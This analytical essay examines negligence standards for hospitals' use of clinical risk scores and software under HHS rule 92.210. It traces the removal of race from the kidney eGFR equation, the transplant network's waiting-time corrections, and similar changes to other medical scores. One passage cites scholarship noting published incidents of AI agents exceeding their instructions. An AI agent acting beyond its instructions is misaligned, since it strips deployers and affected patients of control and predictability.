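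Now suppose the patient has no expert but can show that the American Cancer Society recommends yearly scans. Her claim fails because she has to prove that the doctor met no acceptable standard, and a doctor who departed from this guideline may have followed another that is just as respectable.

Stewart and Peck, who both represent patients, consider this unfair. They argue that it lets the profession write its own defence and weakens the right to cross-examine. They also criticise the quality of guidelines. By 2014, more than 350 organisations had produced nearly 3,000 guidelines, many of which conflicted with one another or were written by people with something to gain. In *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to rely on guidelines that professional bodies had written partly to limit their own members' liability.

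Hall replies that experts hired by one side have the same faults, and that a guideline at least reflects the views of more than one person. He adds that the patient can challenge a guideline with her own expert, and that the defence will usually still need an expert to explain how it applies. His reasoning about the difference between the two sides is sound as long as there are several acceptable ways to treat a patient. Stewart and Peck have the stronger argument about quality, because much depends on how strictly judges decide which guidelines count as authoritative.

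If an association of hospitals published a guideline recommending a yearly audit of every risk score, a hospital that followed it could cite it in its defence, provided a court extended section 6 to this kind of decision. A patient suing a hospital that ignored the guideline would still need an expert to testify that a competent hospital would have done an audit or something equivalent. That should not be hard if the hospital did no checks at all, because it could not point to an acceptable alternative.

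### Breaking a regulation

Sometimes lawmakers have already decided what care requires. If a statute requires headlights after dark and a driver without them hits a cyclist, most US courts treat the breach itself as negligence (negligence per se), unless the driver has a good excuse. The cyclist must still prove that the missing lights caused the accident.

The statute must also be meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred. The owner of the tugs in *The T.J. Hooper* had broken no statute. Hand thought the existing law on ships' radios was irrelevant because it required transmitters, so that ships could call for help, whereas the tugs needed receivers to hear the forecast. The lack of a relevant statute did not help the owner. The trial judge said that the standard changes with knowledge and equipment, even without new legislation.

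States differ on whether the same approach covers regulations, which come from agencies rather than legislatures. In California, breaching a regulation can create a presumption of negligence. New York generally treats a breach only as evidence of negligence, which the jury may weigh with the other evidence.

Although a patient harmed by a biased score seems to be the kind of person 92.210 protects, negligence per se would add little to a claim based on paragraph (b) or (c), except against a hospital that made no effort at all. A court cannot decide that a hospital failed to make reasonable efforts until it has decided what a careful hospital would have done, and the patient would have to prove that in an ordinary negligence claim anyway. A breach of the requirement to appoint a compliance coordinator is easy to see, but a patient would struggle to prove that a missing coordinator caused a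 late diagnosis.

Obeying a regulation is helpful but not conclusive evidence of care. In Hall's example, a doctor who follows a drug label approved by the Food and Drug Administration has good initial evidence of reasonable care. Departing from the label does not by itself prove negligence, because doctors often have sound reasons to prescribe a drug for other uses. Similarly, in *Arpin v. United States* (2008), Judge Posner rejected a finding that a supervising doctor must always examine a trainee's patient in person. The finding rested on one expert, and Medicare's payment rules contradicted it. Stewart and Peck call this a passing comment, since the court upheld the finding of negligence on another ground.

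### Whose practice applies to hospital software

A court judging how a hospital chose and checked a risk score could compare the hospital's conduct with that of clinicians, hospital administrators or software engineers, whose practices differ. Clinicians may judge a score by whether it fits what they see on the ward. Administrators may look at the price and what similar hospitals have bought, while engineers may expect tests on fresh data before anyone uses the score.

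When a nurse or doctor decides whether to follow a score for a particular patient, it makes sense to compare that decision with what other clinicians do. But by that standard, often no clinician will be at fault. Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) argues that people who rely on AI often cannot predict its errors or notice them in time, and that some of the harm is statistical, so bias may be visible only across many cases. A nurse who sees one low score for one disabled patient has little reason to suspect a problem. If every other nurse would have accepted the score too, the nurse was not careless, and any fault lies with whoever chose the score and could have compared its results across thousands of patients.

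In medicine, the duty to audit an AI tool normally falls on the hospital as an organisation. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player lost a leg after doctors put it in a cast that was too tight. The Supreme Court of Illinois held the hospital responsible for its own failure to supervise his treatment. The hospital wanted the court to judge it only by what similar hospitals did. The court accepted evidence of that custom, along with the hospital's bylaws, state regulations and accreditation standards, but treated none of it as conclusive.

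The same approach suits decisions about software, because buying a score and arranging an audit is closer to equipping a tug than to diagnosing glaucoma. Courts deferred to doctors because they trusted them to put patients first and doubted that jurors could judge clinical decisions. Both reasons are weaker for an administrator with a budget to meet. Jurors would still need an expert to explain the statistics, but they also need experts in plenty of ordinary negligence cases, where custom is not binding.

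Software engineers are the natural comparison for the vendor, but it is doubtful whether they have a professional standard like that of doctors. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi argued that a standard based on professional custom suits work that is essential to society and on which experts legitimately disagree, and that it could fit conventional software. He favoured strict liability for AI for the time being because society did not yet depend on AI. He expected that as AI became part of ordinary life, courts would apply ordinary reasonable care where experts could agree on a baseline and the professional standard where they could not. More than a billion people now use AI, so the case for treating it as something society does not depend on is weaker than it was when Choi wrote.

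### Safety records and what a hospital should know

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts examine how an AI system works to trace responsibility to the people behind it. Courts would use the system's built-in safeguards as a proxy for the standard of care, then divide blame among those who developed, adapted, deployed and used it. Under this approach, a hospital that used a system despite receiving the vendor's record of its missing safeguards would find it hard to blame the vendor alone.

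In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents, which act without a human approving each step. They argue that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions put that kind of harm within what a deployer "knows or ought to know". An organisation cannot plead that the agent was unpredictable, because unpredictability is part of the risk it knew about. They extend this argument to tools that staff use without permission, since directors ought to know that such use is common. The owner of the tugs was in a similar position, because the tugs carried radios that it had never supplied or inspected.

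Blycha and colleagues are also promoting their own legal and technical system for registering AI agents, so they have a reason to set the duty high. Still, the basic point about foreseeability is orthodox and applies to risk scores too. Published evidence that one score ranked Black patients too low gives other hospitals a reason to check theirs, but how thorough the check has to be still depends on its cost and the harm at stake. Courts may soon say more about developers. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

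### When there is no custom, or a poor one

Hospitals may not have been auditing decision tools long enough to have a custom worth following. Where there is no custom, courts can still apply ordinary negligence law. Tug owners had no settled custom on radios, so Hand considered what a radio cost, what it could prevent and whether some owners already had one. Early adopters matter because they show that a precaution is feasible. If twenty hospitals audited their scores at modest expense, others of similar size would find it difficult to call an audit impractical.

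A poor custom is more dangerous, and the outcome then depends on the legal test. Suppose that nine hospitals in ten accept a vendor's assurances without checking them. Under a strict custom rule, an injured patient has no claim against those hospitals. Under *Bolam*, they are not liable if responsible experts support the practice for reasons that make sense. Section 5 of the restatement would let the patient's expert testify that competent people in the field regard the practice as inadequate, even though most hospitals follow it. The rule in *The T.J. Hooper* goes furthest, because it would let a court find all those hospitals negligent even if nobody in the field had objected.

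*The T.J. Hooper* is the best guide to the duties in 92.210. HHS wrote the regulation because it thought ordinary use of these tools could be discriminatory, so it would be odd to let ordinary use define reasonable efforts. OCR can still learn from common practice what is affordable and what hospitals of a given size can manage.

Voluntary AI standards may supply a professional consensus before any customary practice develops, but the interests of those who write them matter. The guidelines in *Adams* failed because the bodies that wrote them were protecting their own members. An audit guideline written mainly by companies that sell risk scores would deserve the same suspicion.

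## How agreement on kidney function scores became a duty

The removal of race from the eGFR is an example of a professional consensus becoming a duty that a regulator can enforce. In September 2021, the two main US kidney organisations issued a non-binding recommendation for a new equation without a race adjustment. Ten months later, the national transplant network banned the old equations from its own procedures. HHS also used the old equations as an example when it wrote and explained 92.210. Since 1 May 2025, a covered entity that still uses a race-adjusted eGFR has had to make reasonable efforts to stop it from harming Black patients.

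### Why the equations included race

Measuring kidney function directly takes several hours, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine. One of the first equations, from 1976, used data from 249 white men. In 1999 Andrew Levey and colleagues published a broader one, named after the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study. It included a race term to account for higher creatinine in Black patients than in others with the same kidney function. In the version that laboratories later used, this term raised Black patients' scores by 21 per cent.

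Researchers at the time saw the adjustment for race as progress because it came from including a group at high risk of worsening kidney disease, Delgado, Baweja and colleagues write in *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases* (2021). But fewer than 200 of the 1,628 patients in the 1999 data were Black. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, study staff assigned patients' race, probably by looking at skin colour, whereas Delgado and colleagues describe it as self-identified.

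Levey, Lesley Inker and others published a new equation in 2009, using data from 8,254 people, almost a third of them Black. They found the same pattern and kept a race term, which now raised Black patients' scores by about 16 per cent.

The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle, which produces creatinine. Undark's *Can an Equation to Help Determine Kidney Health Be Racist?* traces this claim to three papers, including a 1978 study in which researchers measured children's chests and arms with tape and callipers. Chi-yuan Hsu, a kidney specialist in San Francisco, tested the claim in 2008 on nearly 3,000 dialysis patients and found that muscle could not account for the difference. The difference in creatinine is real, and the race term was a statistical correction for it, but Hsu told Undark that the exact cause was unknown.

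### What the adjustment did to one patient

Consider an invented patient, a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6 milligrams per decilitre. For a man with creatinine above 0.9, the 2009 equation, which NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference* sets out in full, is as follows (^ means "to the power of"):

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^(age)

Dividing 3.6 by 0.9 gives 4, and 4 to the power of −1.209 is 0.187. The age factor, 0.993 to the power of 50, is 0.704. Multiplying 141 by both numbers gives a score of 18.6. If the laboratory has recorded the man as Black, it multiplies the score by 1.159, which raises it to 21.5.

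The 2021 equation has the same form but slightly different numbers, and no race term:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^(age)

The man's score is now 142 × 0.189 × 0.733, or 19.7, whatever his race.

The difference matters because a patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to gain waiting time for a kidney transplant only when the score falls to 20. The last column of the table shows the creatinine level at which a 50-year-old man reaches that score.

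| Equation | The man's score | Creatinine needed for a score of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, not recorded as Black | 18.6 | 3.39 |
| 2009, recorded as Black | 21.5 | 3.83 |
| 2021, any race | 19.7 | 3.56 |

Under the 2009 equation, the man could start waiting if he was white but not if he was Black. When a white man's score reached 20, a Black man with identical results would have scored 23.2. If the Black man's score fell by 2 points a year (an invented rate), he would start waiting about 19 months later than the white man. The 2021 equation removes that gap by making it easier for Black men to qualify and harder for everyone else. A white man with a creatinine level of 3.5 would have qualified before but does not now.

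### Students, hospitals and Congress

Around 2016, medical students and some doctors began to object to the race term. Naomi Nkinsi, a student at the University of Washington, asked her classmates whether a kidney from a white donor would become Black once it was inside her. In 2017, Beth Israel in Boston became the first hospital to change its calculation, according to For The Record, a trade magazine.

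Most of the early withdrawals came in 2020, after the murder of George Floyd and during the pandemic. The University of Washington dropped the race term on 1 June. Consumer Reports lists Mass General Brigham and hospitals linked to the University of California, San Francisco, among those that followed that year. At Mount Sinai in New York, more than 1,600 people signed a students' petition, and the hospital dropped the term in December. The University of California, Davis, did the same in May 2021.

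Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones widened the argument in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2020). They listed race-adjusted tools from many fields of medicine, including the eGFR, and argued that such tools could direct attention and resources towards white patients. They proposed testing each race term by asking whether good evidence supports it, whether the difference has a plausible cause, and whether the adjustment would reduce or increase inequality. There was decent evidence for the difference that the eGFR adjusted for, but no established cause. In September 2020, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Cory Booker and Ron Wyden and Representative Barbara Lee wrote to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, part of HHS, to request a review of race-based clinical algorithms.

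Some kidney specialists thought the hospitals were moving too fast. Levey and his coauthors called for "a more cautious approach" in a 2020 commentary quoted by MDedge. They wanted to keep the estimates accurate, tell patients how race was used, and accommodate anyone who did not want to be classified by race. Lower scores can also do harm, because doctors use the eGFR to set drug doses. A 2021 study of 340 Black patients found that removing the race term could lead doctors to give too little chemotherapy, or none. Another study estimated that about 2 per cent of Black people accepted as living kidney donors might no longer qualify.

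The first hospitals to drop the race term had no new equation, so they generally kept the old one and left the term out when calculating Black patients' scores. Later tests showed that this increased the typical error for Black patients. A hospital could therefore have had respectable reasons for keeping the race term in 2020, and it would be hard to call that choice unreasonable in hindsight.

### The task force and its equation

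The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology announced a joint task force in July 2020. It included two Black patients as well as specialists in kidney disease, laboratory medicine, drug dosing and health inequality. Over ten months, its members heard testimony and narrowed 26 ways of estimating kidney function to five. Delgado, Baweja and colleagues' final report, *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* (2022), lists the six things they compared, including accuracy, ease of adoption and consequences for patients.

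The report first appeared online on 23 September 2021. The members unanimously recommended that every US laboratory switch immediately to the 2021 equation. They also wanted doctors to make more use of cystatin C, a blood protein that gives a second estimate of kidney function without using race.

The researchers who developed the 2021 equation had tested it on 4,050 people whose kidney function had been measured directly. The table shows the median error of four methods in the usual eGFR units.

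| Method | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2021 equation with cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

The 2021 creatinine equation is no more accurate than the one it replaced. Its typical error for Black patients is almost the same size as before but in the opposite direction, its error for everyone else is larger, and the gap between the groups has grown. But the direction of the error matters because a score that is too high can delay a referral or a place on the transplant list, while one that is too low brings them forward but may reduce a drug dose unnecessarily. For both groups, more than 85 per cent of the new estimates were within 30 per cent of the measured value, which is accurate enough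 for many clinical decisions. The task force therefore chose partly on values, seeking an equation without race whose consequences did not fall disproportionately on any one group.

Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, rejects that choice. He argues that the old equation led to the same treatment for Black and other patients with the same measured kidney function, and that the new one is projected to remove a diagnosis of kidney disease from 5.51 million people who are not Black. The new equation's developers projected that about 3.2 million non-Black people would lose the diagnosis and roughly 600,000 Black adults would gain it. Adding cystatin C would avoid much of this problem, but the test costs more and results can take days.

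Delgado and colleagues had also cautioned in the task force's interim report that research had not "conclusively attributed" racial disparities in health care to the race term. Black Americans were already less likely to reach a transplant list in the 1980s, before laboratories used any of these equations.

### How laboratories responded

When the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology announced the final report, they urged laboratories to switch "as rapidly as possible" but accepted that it would take time (*National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology Release New Way*, 2021). The task force had reason to press them because, according to a passage quoted by Healio (2021), earlier recommendations on kidney testing had taken "years, if not decades" to put into practice.

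This change was easier than most because laboratories already measured creatinine and knew each patient's age and sex, so they only had to alter their software. The American Medical Association's *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care* says that the Veterans Affairs health system told all its laboratories to switch by 1 April 2022, about six months after the recommendation, and that most reported doing so.

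The American Kidney Fund's *eGFR Test Change* reports that most US laboratory companies, doctors' offices and hospitals have removed the race adjustment, but still advises patients to check. The National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)* notes that some laboratories still report the MDRD equation, the older of the two with a race term. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions moving away from race-based tools generally.

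A laboratory that ignored the recommendation faced no penalty from the kidney organisations, which could only persuade. The transplant network had more power.

### The transplant network's ban and its order to restore time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules for sharing donated organs. Until July 2022, its policy did not say whether hospitals should include race when calculating eGFR, according to a sample patient letter from the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2023). The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which ran the network, has since relied on that fact in its defence against a patients' lawsuit, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*.

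In June 2022 the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) voted to ban race-adjusted scores from its procedures, and the ban took effect on 27 July. OPTN said the adjustment had led to "a systemic underestimation of kidney disease severity for many Black patients". It allowed hospitals to correct a patient's waiting time but did not require them to.

A ban on future use did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost. In August the network proposed a way to restore it, but again let each hospital decide whether to take part. By the time the board voted on 5 December, the proposal made participation compulsory. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2022) gives its effective date as 5 January 2023. According to UNOS's *Implementation notice* (2023), each transplant programme had until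 3 January 2024 to notify every patient on its list, identify the Black patients whom the old equations had delayed, apply to have their lost time restored and certify that it had finished.

That meant searching old medical records for test results that would have qualified a patient sooner. Good Morning America reported that more than 14,300 patients had regained waiting time by mid-March 2024. Schold, a researcher quoted by CU Anschutz, found that 32 per cent of Black candidates' listings received a correction in roughly the first year.

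Khazanchi and colleagues (2026) studied 181,314 transplant candidates, 31 per cent of whom were Black. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had regained waiting time, according to HealthDay. The median gain was 1.7 years, which is a lot compared with the average wait of three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). After the order, Black candidates received 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings, according to Mass General Brigham. The researchers compared rates before and after a national policy change, so other changes in the same period may explain part of the increase.

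These corrections are better evidence of harm than the task force had in 2021. The records showed that thousands of identifiable people would have qualified sooner without the race term, but not how much the term contributed to late referrals or other inequalities in kidney care.

### Objections to the order

The network found that some hospitals needed more direction. The proposal in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) would require each programme to write down how it confirms a patient's race, where it looks for old test results and how it informs patients. Each programme would also have to tell everyone registered since 4 January 2024 whether it had found evidence and applied for a correction.

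Transplant hospitals were the only member group to oppose the proposal. They objected mainly to notifying past patients, which they expected to take staff away from other work. Four of the five network committees that commented had similar concerns. The sponsoring committee kept the requirement but gave hospitals a year to comply. It decided against a standard list of places to search, because hospitals differ in size and record systems. The board approved the changes in June 2025, and they took effect on 10 September, according to OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025).

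A more basic objection is that the order depends on race. Only candidates registered as Black can regain waiting time, and because waiting time affects priority, a correction for one person can push others back. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, has attacked a separate federal transplant programme, IOTA, arguing that organ allocation must follow medical criteria and not race. Someone could make a similar argument against the waiting-time order. The best reply is that race alone is not enough to regain time, because a hospital must also find a test result showing that the patient would have qualified earlier if the equation had ignored race.

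### HHS adopts the example

HHS published its first version of 92.210 eight days after the transplant network's ban took effect. By the time of the final rule in May 2024, the race-adjusted eGFR was an obvious example for the preamble. A preamble explains a regulation without adding duties, but a hospital that had read this one could hardly claim not to know about the problem.

The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) was more specific in its 10 January 2025 letter to covered entities, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*. The letter used the race-adjusted eGFR equation to illustrate how the duties to identify and mitigate work together. OCR wrote that because information about the equation was public, covered entities "must make efforts to mitigate risk of racial discrimination in its use".

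The letter allows a hospital to keep using the old equation, but the hospital must make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients recorded as Black get the same referrals, transplant listings and other services as they would if it had recorded them as non-Black. OCR suggested that hospitals do this by either switching to an equation without race or making sure that staff follow proper protocols when they use the old one.

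The second option makes little sense in practice. To find out what the hypothetical 50-year-old would have received if he were not Black, staff would have to calculate his score without the race term and act on 18.6 instead of 21.5. If they did that every time, the race term would have no purpose.

Switching to the 2021 equation does not quite meet OCR's comparison either. A 50-year-old Black man with a creatinine level of 3.5 scores 22.3 on the 2009 equation with the race term and 19.2 without it, which is the score a white man of the same age and creatinine level would get. The 2021 equation gives both men 20.4, just above the transplant threshold, whereas 19.2 is below it. OCR nevertheless treats the switch as a way to mitigate the risk, presumably because race no longer affects the score.

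OCR also wrote that the adjustment "has been shown to lead to" fewer referrals to kidney specialists, a stronger claim than Delgado and colleagues made in 2021. The effect on transplant waiting time is easier to defend because it follows directly from the multiplication and the threshold.

### The argument that continued use was unreasonable

The history supports the argument that a hospital acted unreasonably if it kept using the old equation. A recognised body had found the race adjustment harmful, the finding was public, a tested substitute existed, and switching was cheap.

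| Premise | Event that supplied it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A recognised body found the adjustment harmful | The transplant network's decision to ban it | June 2022 |
| The finding was public | The network's published policy | By 27 July 2022 |
| A tested substitute existed | The 2021 equation and the task force's final report | 23 September 2021 |
| Switching was cheap | Software changes, as at Veterans Affairs | September 2021 to April 2022 |

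The task force published its recommendation and the new equation on the same day, but it does not deserve credit for all four, because it recommended a replacement without finding that the old equation had caused the disparities in care. The transplant network went further, stating that the adjustment had led to underestimates of how ill many Black patients were.

The argument may not need a finding of actual harm, because the duty in 92.210 is to mitigate a risk. The task force's advice to abandon the adjustment therefore seems to be enough for the first premise, in which case all four premises were in place on 23 September 2021.

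The premise about cost is true for laboratories but leaves out the harm to patients. Some people lost a diagnosis or had to wait longer to qualify for a transplant, and some Black patients may get lower drug doses than they need. The argument therefore also assumes that these harms do not outweigh the benefits of switching. The task force considered the harms and reached that conclusion, which gives a hospital without its own kidney researchers a good reason to accept the recommendation. That reason would be weaker if another recognised body had looked at the same evidence and recommended keeping race in the equation.

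The conclusion is also slightly too broad. As OCR's letter makes clear, section 92.210 allows a hospital to keep the old equation if it takes reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The four premises show only that it was unreasonable to keep using the equation without such steps.

### When a hospital was first in breach

An unreasonable practice breaches a duty only if the duty exists at the time, so the date depends on which duty is in question.

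Negligence law already applied when the task force reported. A hospital would have been allowed time to change its software, and the Veterans Affairs deadline suggests that about six months was enough. From roughly April 2022, a patient could have argued that a careful hospital would have switched to the new equation. The hospital could have answered that many others still used the old one. That might have been a complete defence under a strict custom rule. It would have carried less weight if a court treated the choice of equation like the choice of equipment in *The T.J. Hooper*.

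From 27 July 2022, the network's policy barred kidney transplant programmes from using a race-adjusted eGFR to qualify patients for waiting time. The order to restore lost time required programmes to finish their reviews by 3 January 2024. Neither rule applied to hospitals that used the eGFR only to diagnose kidney disease or set drug doses.

The ban on discrimination in paragraph (a) of 92.210 applied to covered entities in general from 5 July 2024. A hospital whose use of the old equation disadvantaged Black patients may have been in breach from that day, depending on what OCR or a court would have to establish. A hospital could first breach the duties to make reasonable efforts on 1 May 2025. By then the 2021 equation had been available for more than three and a half years, and OCR had sent its letter 111 days earlier. A hospital still using the race term on that date, with no safeguards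 and no plan to change, was in breach of paragraph (c). If it had never checked which equation its laboratory used, it had probably breached paragraph (b) as well.

A hospital that switched to the 2021 equation should still include it on its list of tools under (b), because the equation omits race but uses age and sex, which 92.210 also covers. OCR indicated in its letter that a variable such as age is more likely than race to have a sound clinical purpose and may not need extensive mitigation.

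The kidney organisations' advice is also still changing. On 1 June 2026, a coalition of pharmacy organisations working with the National Kidney Foundation (2026) urged hospitals to use the 2021 equation for medication decisions too. Many still use the 1976 equation for these decisions, which was based on 249 white men. It includes age and sex but not race, so it falls under (b). The recommendation is public and the substitute exists, but the coalition argued from accuracy and patient safety. It did not find that the 1976 equation harms a group protected by Section 1557. Until a recognised body finds such harm, or at least a serious risk of it, a hospital that keeps the older equation for drug doses has a much better defence than one that kept the race adjustment.

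## What is reasonable when specialists disagree about a score

Kidney specialists gave hospitals a clear instruction, because their two main organisations agreed on one tested replacement for the old equation. Other specialties have also dropped race adjustments since 2021, but some took years to agree on what should replace them, and others agreed only in part. Researchers have also found that some scores predict some patients' risk better when they include race. If hospitals can tell which efforts are reasonable from what specialists agree on, they need another guide when specialists disagree.

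| Score | What the race adjustment did | Who dropped it | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaginal birth after caesarean | Lowered the predicted chance of success for Black and Hispanic women | The research network behind the calculator, 2021 | Long-term high blood pressure took the place of race |
| Urinary infection in young children | Counted white girls, and boys who were not Black, as higher risk | The American Academy of Pediatrics, which retired its guideline in 2021 | A separate calculator dropped race in 2022 |
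| Lung function | Lowered the healthy result expected of Black patients | The American Thoracic Society, 2023 | One average equation for everyone |
| Heart attack and stroke | Estimated risk separately by race | An American Heart Association group, 2023 | Treatment guidelines adopted the new equations in 2025 and 2026 |

### The childbirth calculator

A woman who has had a caesarean can often choose between planning another and attempting a vaginal birth. In 2007 the Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units Network, a US research group, created a calculator to predict whether the attempt would succeed. *Automating Racism* explains that a score of 60 per cent became important because women who attempted a vaginal birth with a lower score had twice the complications of women with similar scores who scheduled a caesarean.

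*Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) reports that Black and Hispanic women had half the odds of a recommendation for vaginal birth. In an invented example, a white woman has a 70 per cent chance of success, or odds of 7 to 3. Halving those odds gives a Black woman of the same age, weight and history a score of about 54 per cent, so a doctor who relies on the 60 per cent threshold would steer only the Black woman towards surgery.

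A repeat caesarean may have been the more dangerous choice. In *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode*, Black and Latinx women had severe complications more often with planned repeat caesareans than with vaginal births, while white women had similar rates with both. However, this comparison makes attempting a vaginal birth look safer than it is, because the researchers separately counted attempts that ended in an unplanned caesarean, and those carry more risk.

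By 2021 researchers had evidence that long-term high blood pressure, which is more common among Black and Hispanic women, explained the difference in risk. The network replaced race with blood pressure in the calculator. The effect on births is harder to establish. *Racial, Ethnic, and Geographic Differences in Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery* reports that the US rate of vaginal birth after caesarean rose from 10.0 per cent in 2011 to 14.7 per cent in 2021. Because the rate was already rising under the old calculator, a further rise would not prove that the new one had helped. Even so, a hospital that kept the old version after May 2025 would struggle to defend that decision, because the network that built the calculator had replaced it four years earlier.

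### The retired infection guideline

Doctors often need a catheter to get a clean urine sample from a feverish baby, so they try to test only those likely to have an infection. *Disparities in Urine Testing Among Febrile Children in US Emergency Departments* reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics' 2011 guideline included race among the risk factors. This gave doctors less reason to test Black children. According to Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues, the academy decided in 2020 to remove race from all its guidance.

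When a guideline is retired, hospitals still have to choose what to use instead. One health system wrote its own instructions that did not use race and released them in April 2021, according to *Applying Quality Improvement Methodology to Standardize Pediatric Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis*. Smaller hospitals could use UTICalc, an online calculator whose history Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) trace in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*. Its developers tried removing race in 2020 and found that this narrowed the racial gap in detection but hardly changed the number of infections found. They kept race at first and added an alert for children whose result depended on it. In 2022 they replaced race with the length of the fever and any history of urinary infection.

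Anderson and colleagues compared the first version with the 2022 version. The 2022 version came closer to detecting infections equally often in Black and other children. Of 112 Black children, it recommended a catheter for 27 who would not have had that recommendation under the first version, and dropped the recommendation for 7. Of 180 other children, it added the recommendation for 8 and dropped it for 35. But the expected value of the children's outcomes was almost identical under both versions, and the gap between the groups did not shrink by a statistically significant amount.

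Removing race may still have affected the children, since the comparison of decisions included only 292 of them and could easily miss a modest effect. The researchers also valued outcomes by what an insurer or patient might pay, which may leave out much of what a missed infection or a needless catheter means to a family.

### The lung test that affects jobs and pensions

Doctors test lungs by measuring how much air a patient can breathe out and comparing it with the amount expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The older equations for calculating the expected amount gave lower values for Black patients, so the same result looked healthier if the patient was Black.

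Suppose a Black man breathes out 2.7 litres in one second. If the old equation predicts 3.6 litres and the new one predicts 4.0 (all invented figures), his result drops from 75 to 67.5 per cent of normal. A national standard for firefighters rules out anyone below 70 per cent, so he could lose the job under the new equation. If he is a veteran claiming for lung damage, the same drop could raise his disability rating from 10 to 30 per cent.

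Researchers applied both sets of equations to data from 369,077 people in US and British studies, and used a representative US survey to project national effects. They estimated that the switch could change whether 12.5 million people count as having impaired breathing. Findings of impairment without blocked airways would rise by 141 per cent among Black people and fall by 69 per cent among white people. About 754,000 Black adults might no longer qualify as firefighters, while 1.27 million white adults might newly qualify, though most of these adults will never apply. Annual disability payments would rise by about $1.1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans.

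The two sets of equations were about equally good at predicting symptoms, hospital admissions and deaths. For Black patients, the new set detects more illness but also raises more false alarms, and for white and Hispanic patients it does the reverse. In another experiment, surgeons who saw results without the race adjustment were less likely to recommend removing a Black patient's lung cancer, which might deny the patient a cure or spare them a dangerous operation.

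The American Thoracic Society recommended the new equation in April 2023. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* sets out much of the evidence for it, including the finding that poor lung function carries a similar risk of death whatever the patient's race. The old equations may also have treated damage as normal, if many of the Black people in the supposedly healthy reference group already had early lung disease. But nobody yet knows how many of the newly flagged patients are ill. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the switch increased the number of Black patients with signs of restricted lungs by nearly 40 per cent. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* reports a similar shift at a hospital that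 serves many poorer patients. Both papers study how doctors would label patients, so they don't show whether the new labels improve anyone's health.

The new equation still reflects race to some extent. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out that it is a weighted average of the old race-specific equations, and that "race neutral" means only that the same equation is used for everyone.

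Professional bodies also changed their recommendations at different speeds. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Assessments of Lung Function* reported in 2025 that the American Medical Association's guides to permanent impairment still recommended race-based equations, although the next update would change this. Most US states use these guides for workers' compensation. A laboratory could therefore follow the thoracic society when diagnosing a patient and the medical association when assessing the same patient's compensation claim, and get different results from the same breathing test.

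### Heart risk and the treatment threshold

From 2013, US cardiologists estimated a patient's ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke with the pooled cohort equations, which used race and tended to overestimate the risk. The American Heart Association's replacement, PREVENT, omits race, includes kidney function and uses more recent data. It also gives lower estimates, so fewer patients reach the 7.5 per cent risk at which guidelines then recommended statins to lower cholesterol.

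Diao, Shi and colleagues, in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*, estimated what would happen if doctors adopted PREVENT but kept the existing thresholds, by applying both sets of equations to 7,765 adults in a national health survey. The number of people taking or eligible for statins would fall by 14.3 million, and for blood pressure drugs by 2.6 million. Over ten years this could lead to 107,000 additional heart attacks and strokes, although 57,800 fewer people would develop diabetes, a side effect of statins. The share of adults eligible for statins would fall by 9.9 percentage points among Black adults and 8.0 points among white adults. The larger drop for Black adults is worrying because PREVENT also underestimated their risk more than it underestimated white adults' risk.

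The projection depended on the thresholds staying the same, but the 2025 blood pressure guideline adopted PREVENT and lowered the relevant threshold from 10 to 7.5 per cent. *Shifting Thresholds* (Metlock, Nriagu and colleagues, 2026) estimated that this made about 420,000 more adults eligible for treatment, an increase of less than 1 per cent. About 101,000 people lost eligibility. About 41 per cent of them were Black, compared with 10 per cent of all adults in the study, but the 41 per cent figure is based on only a handful of survey participants.

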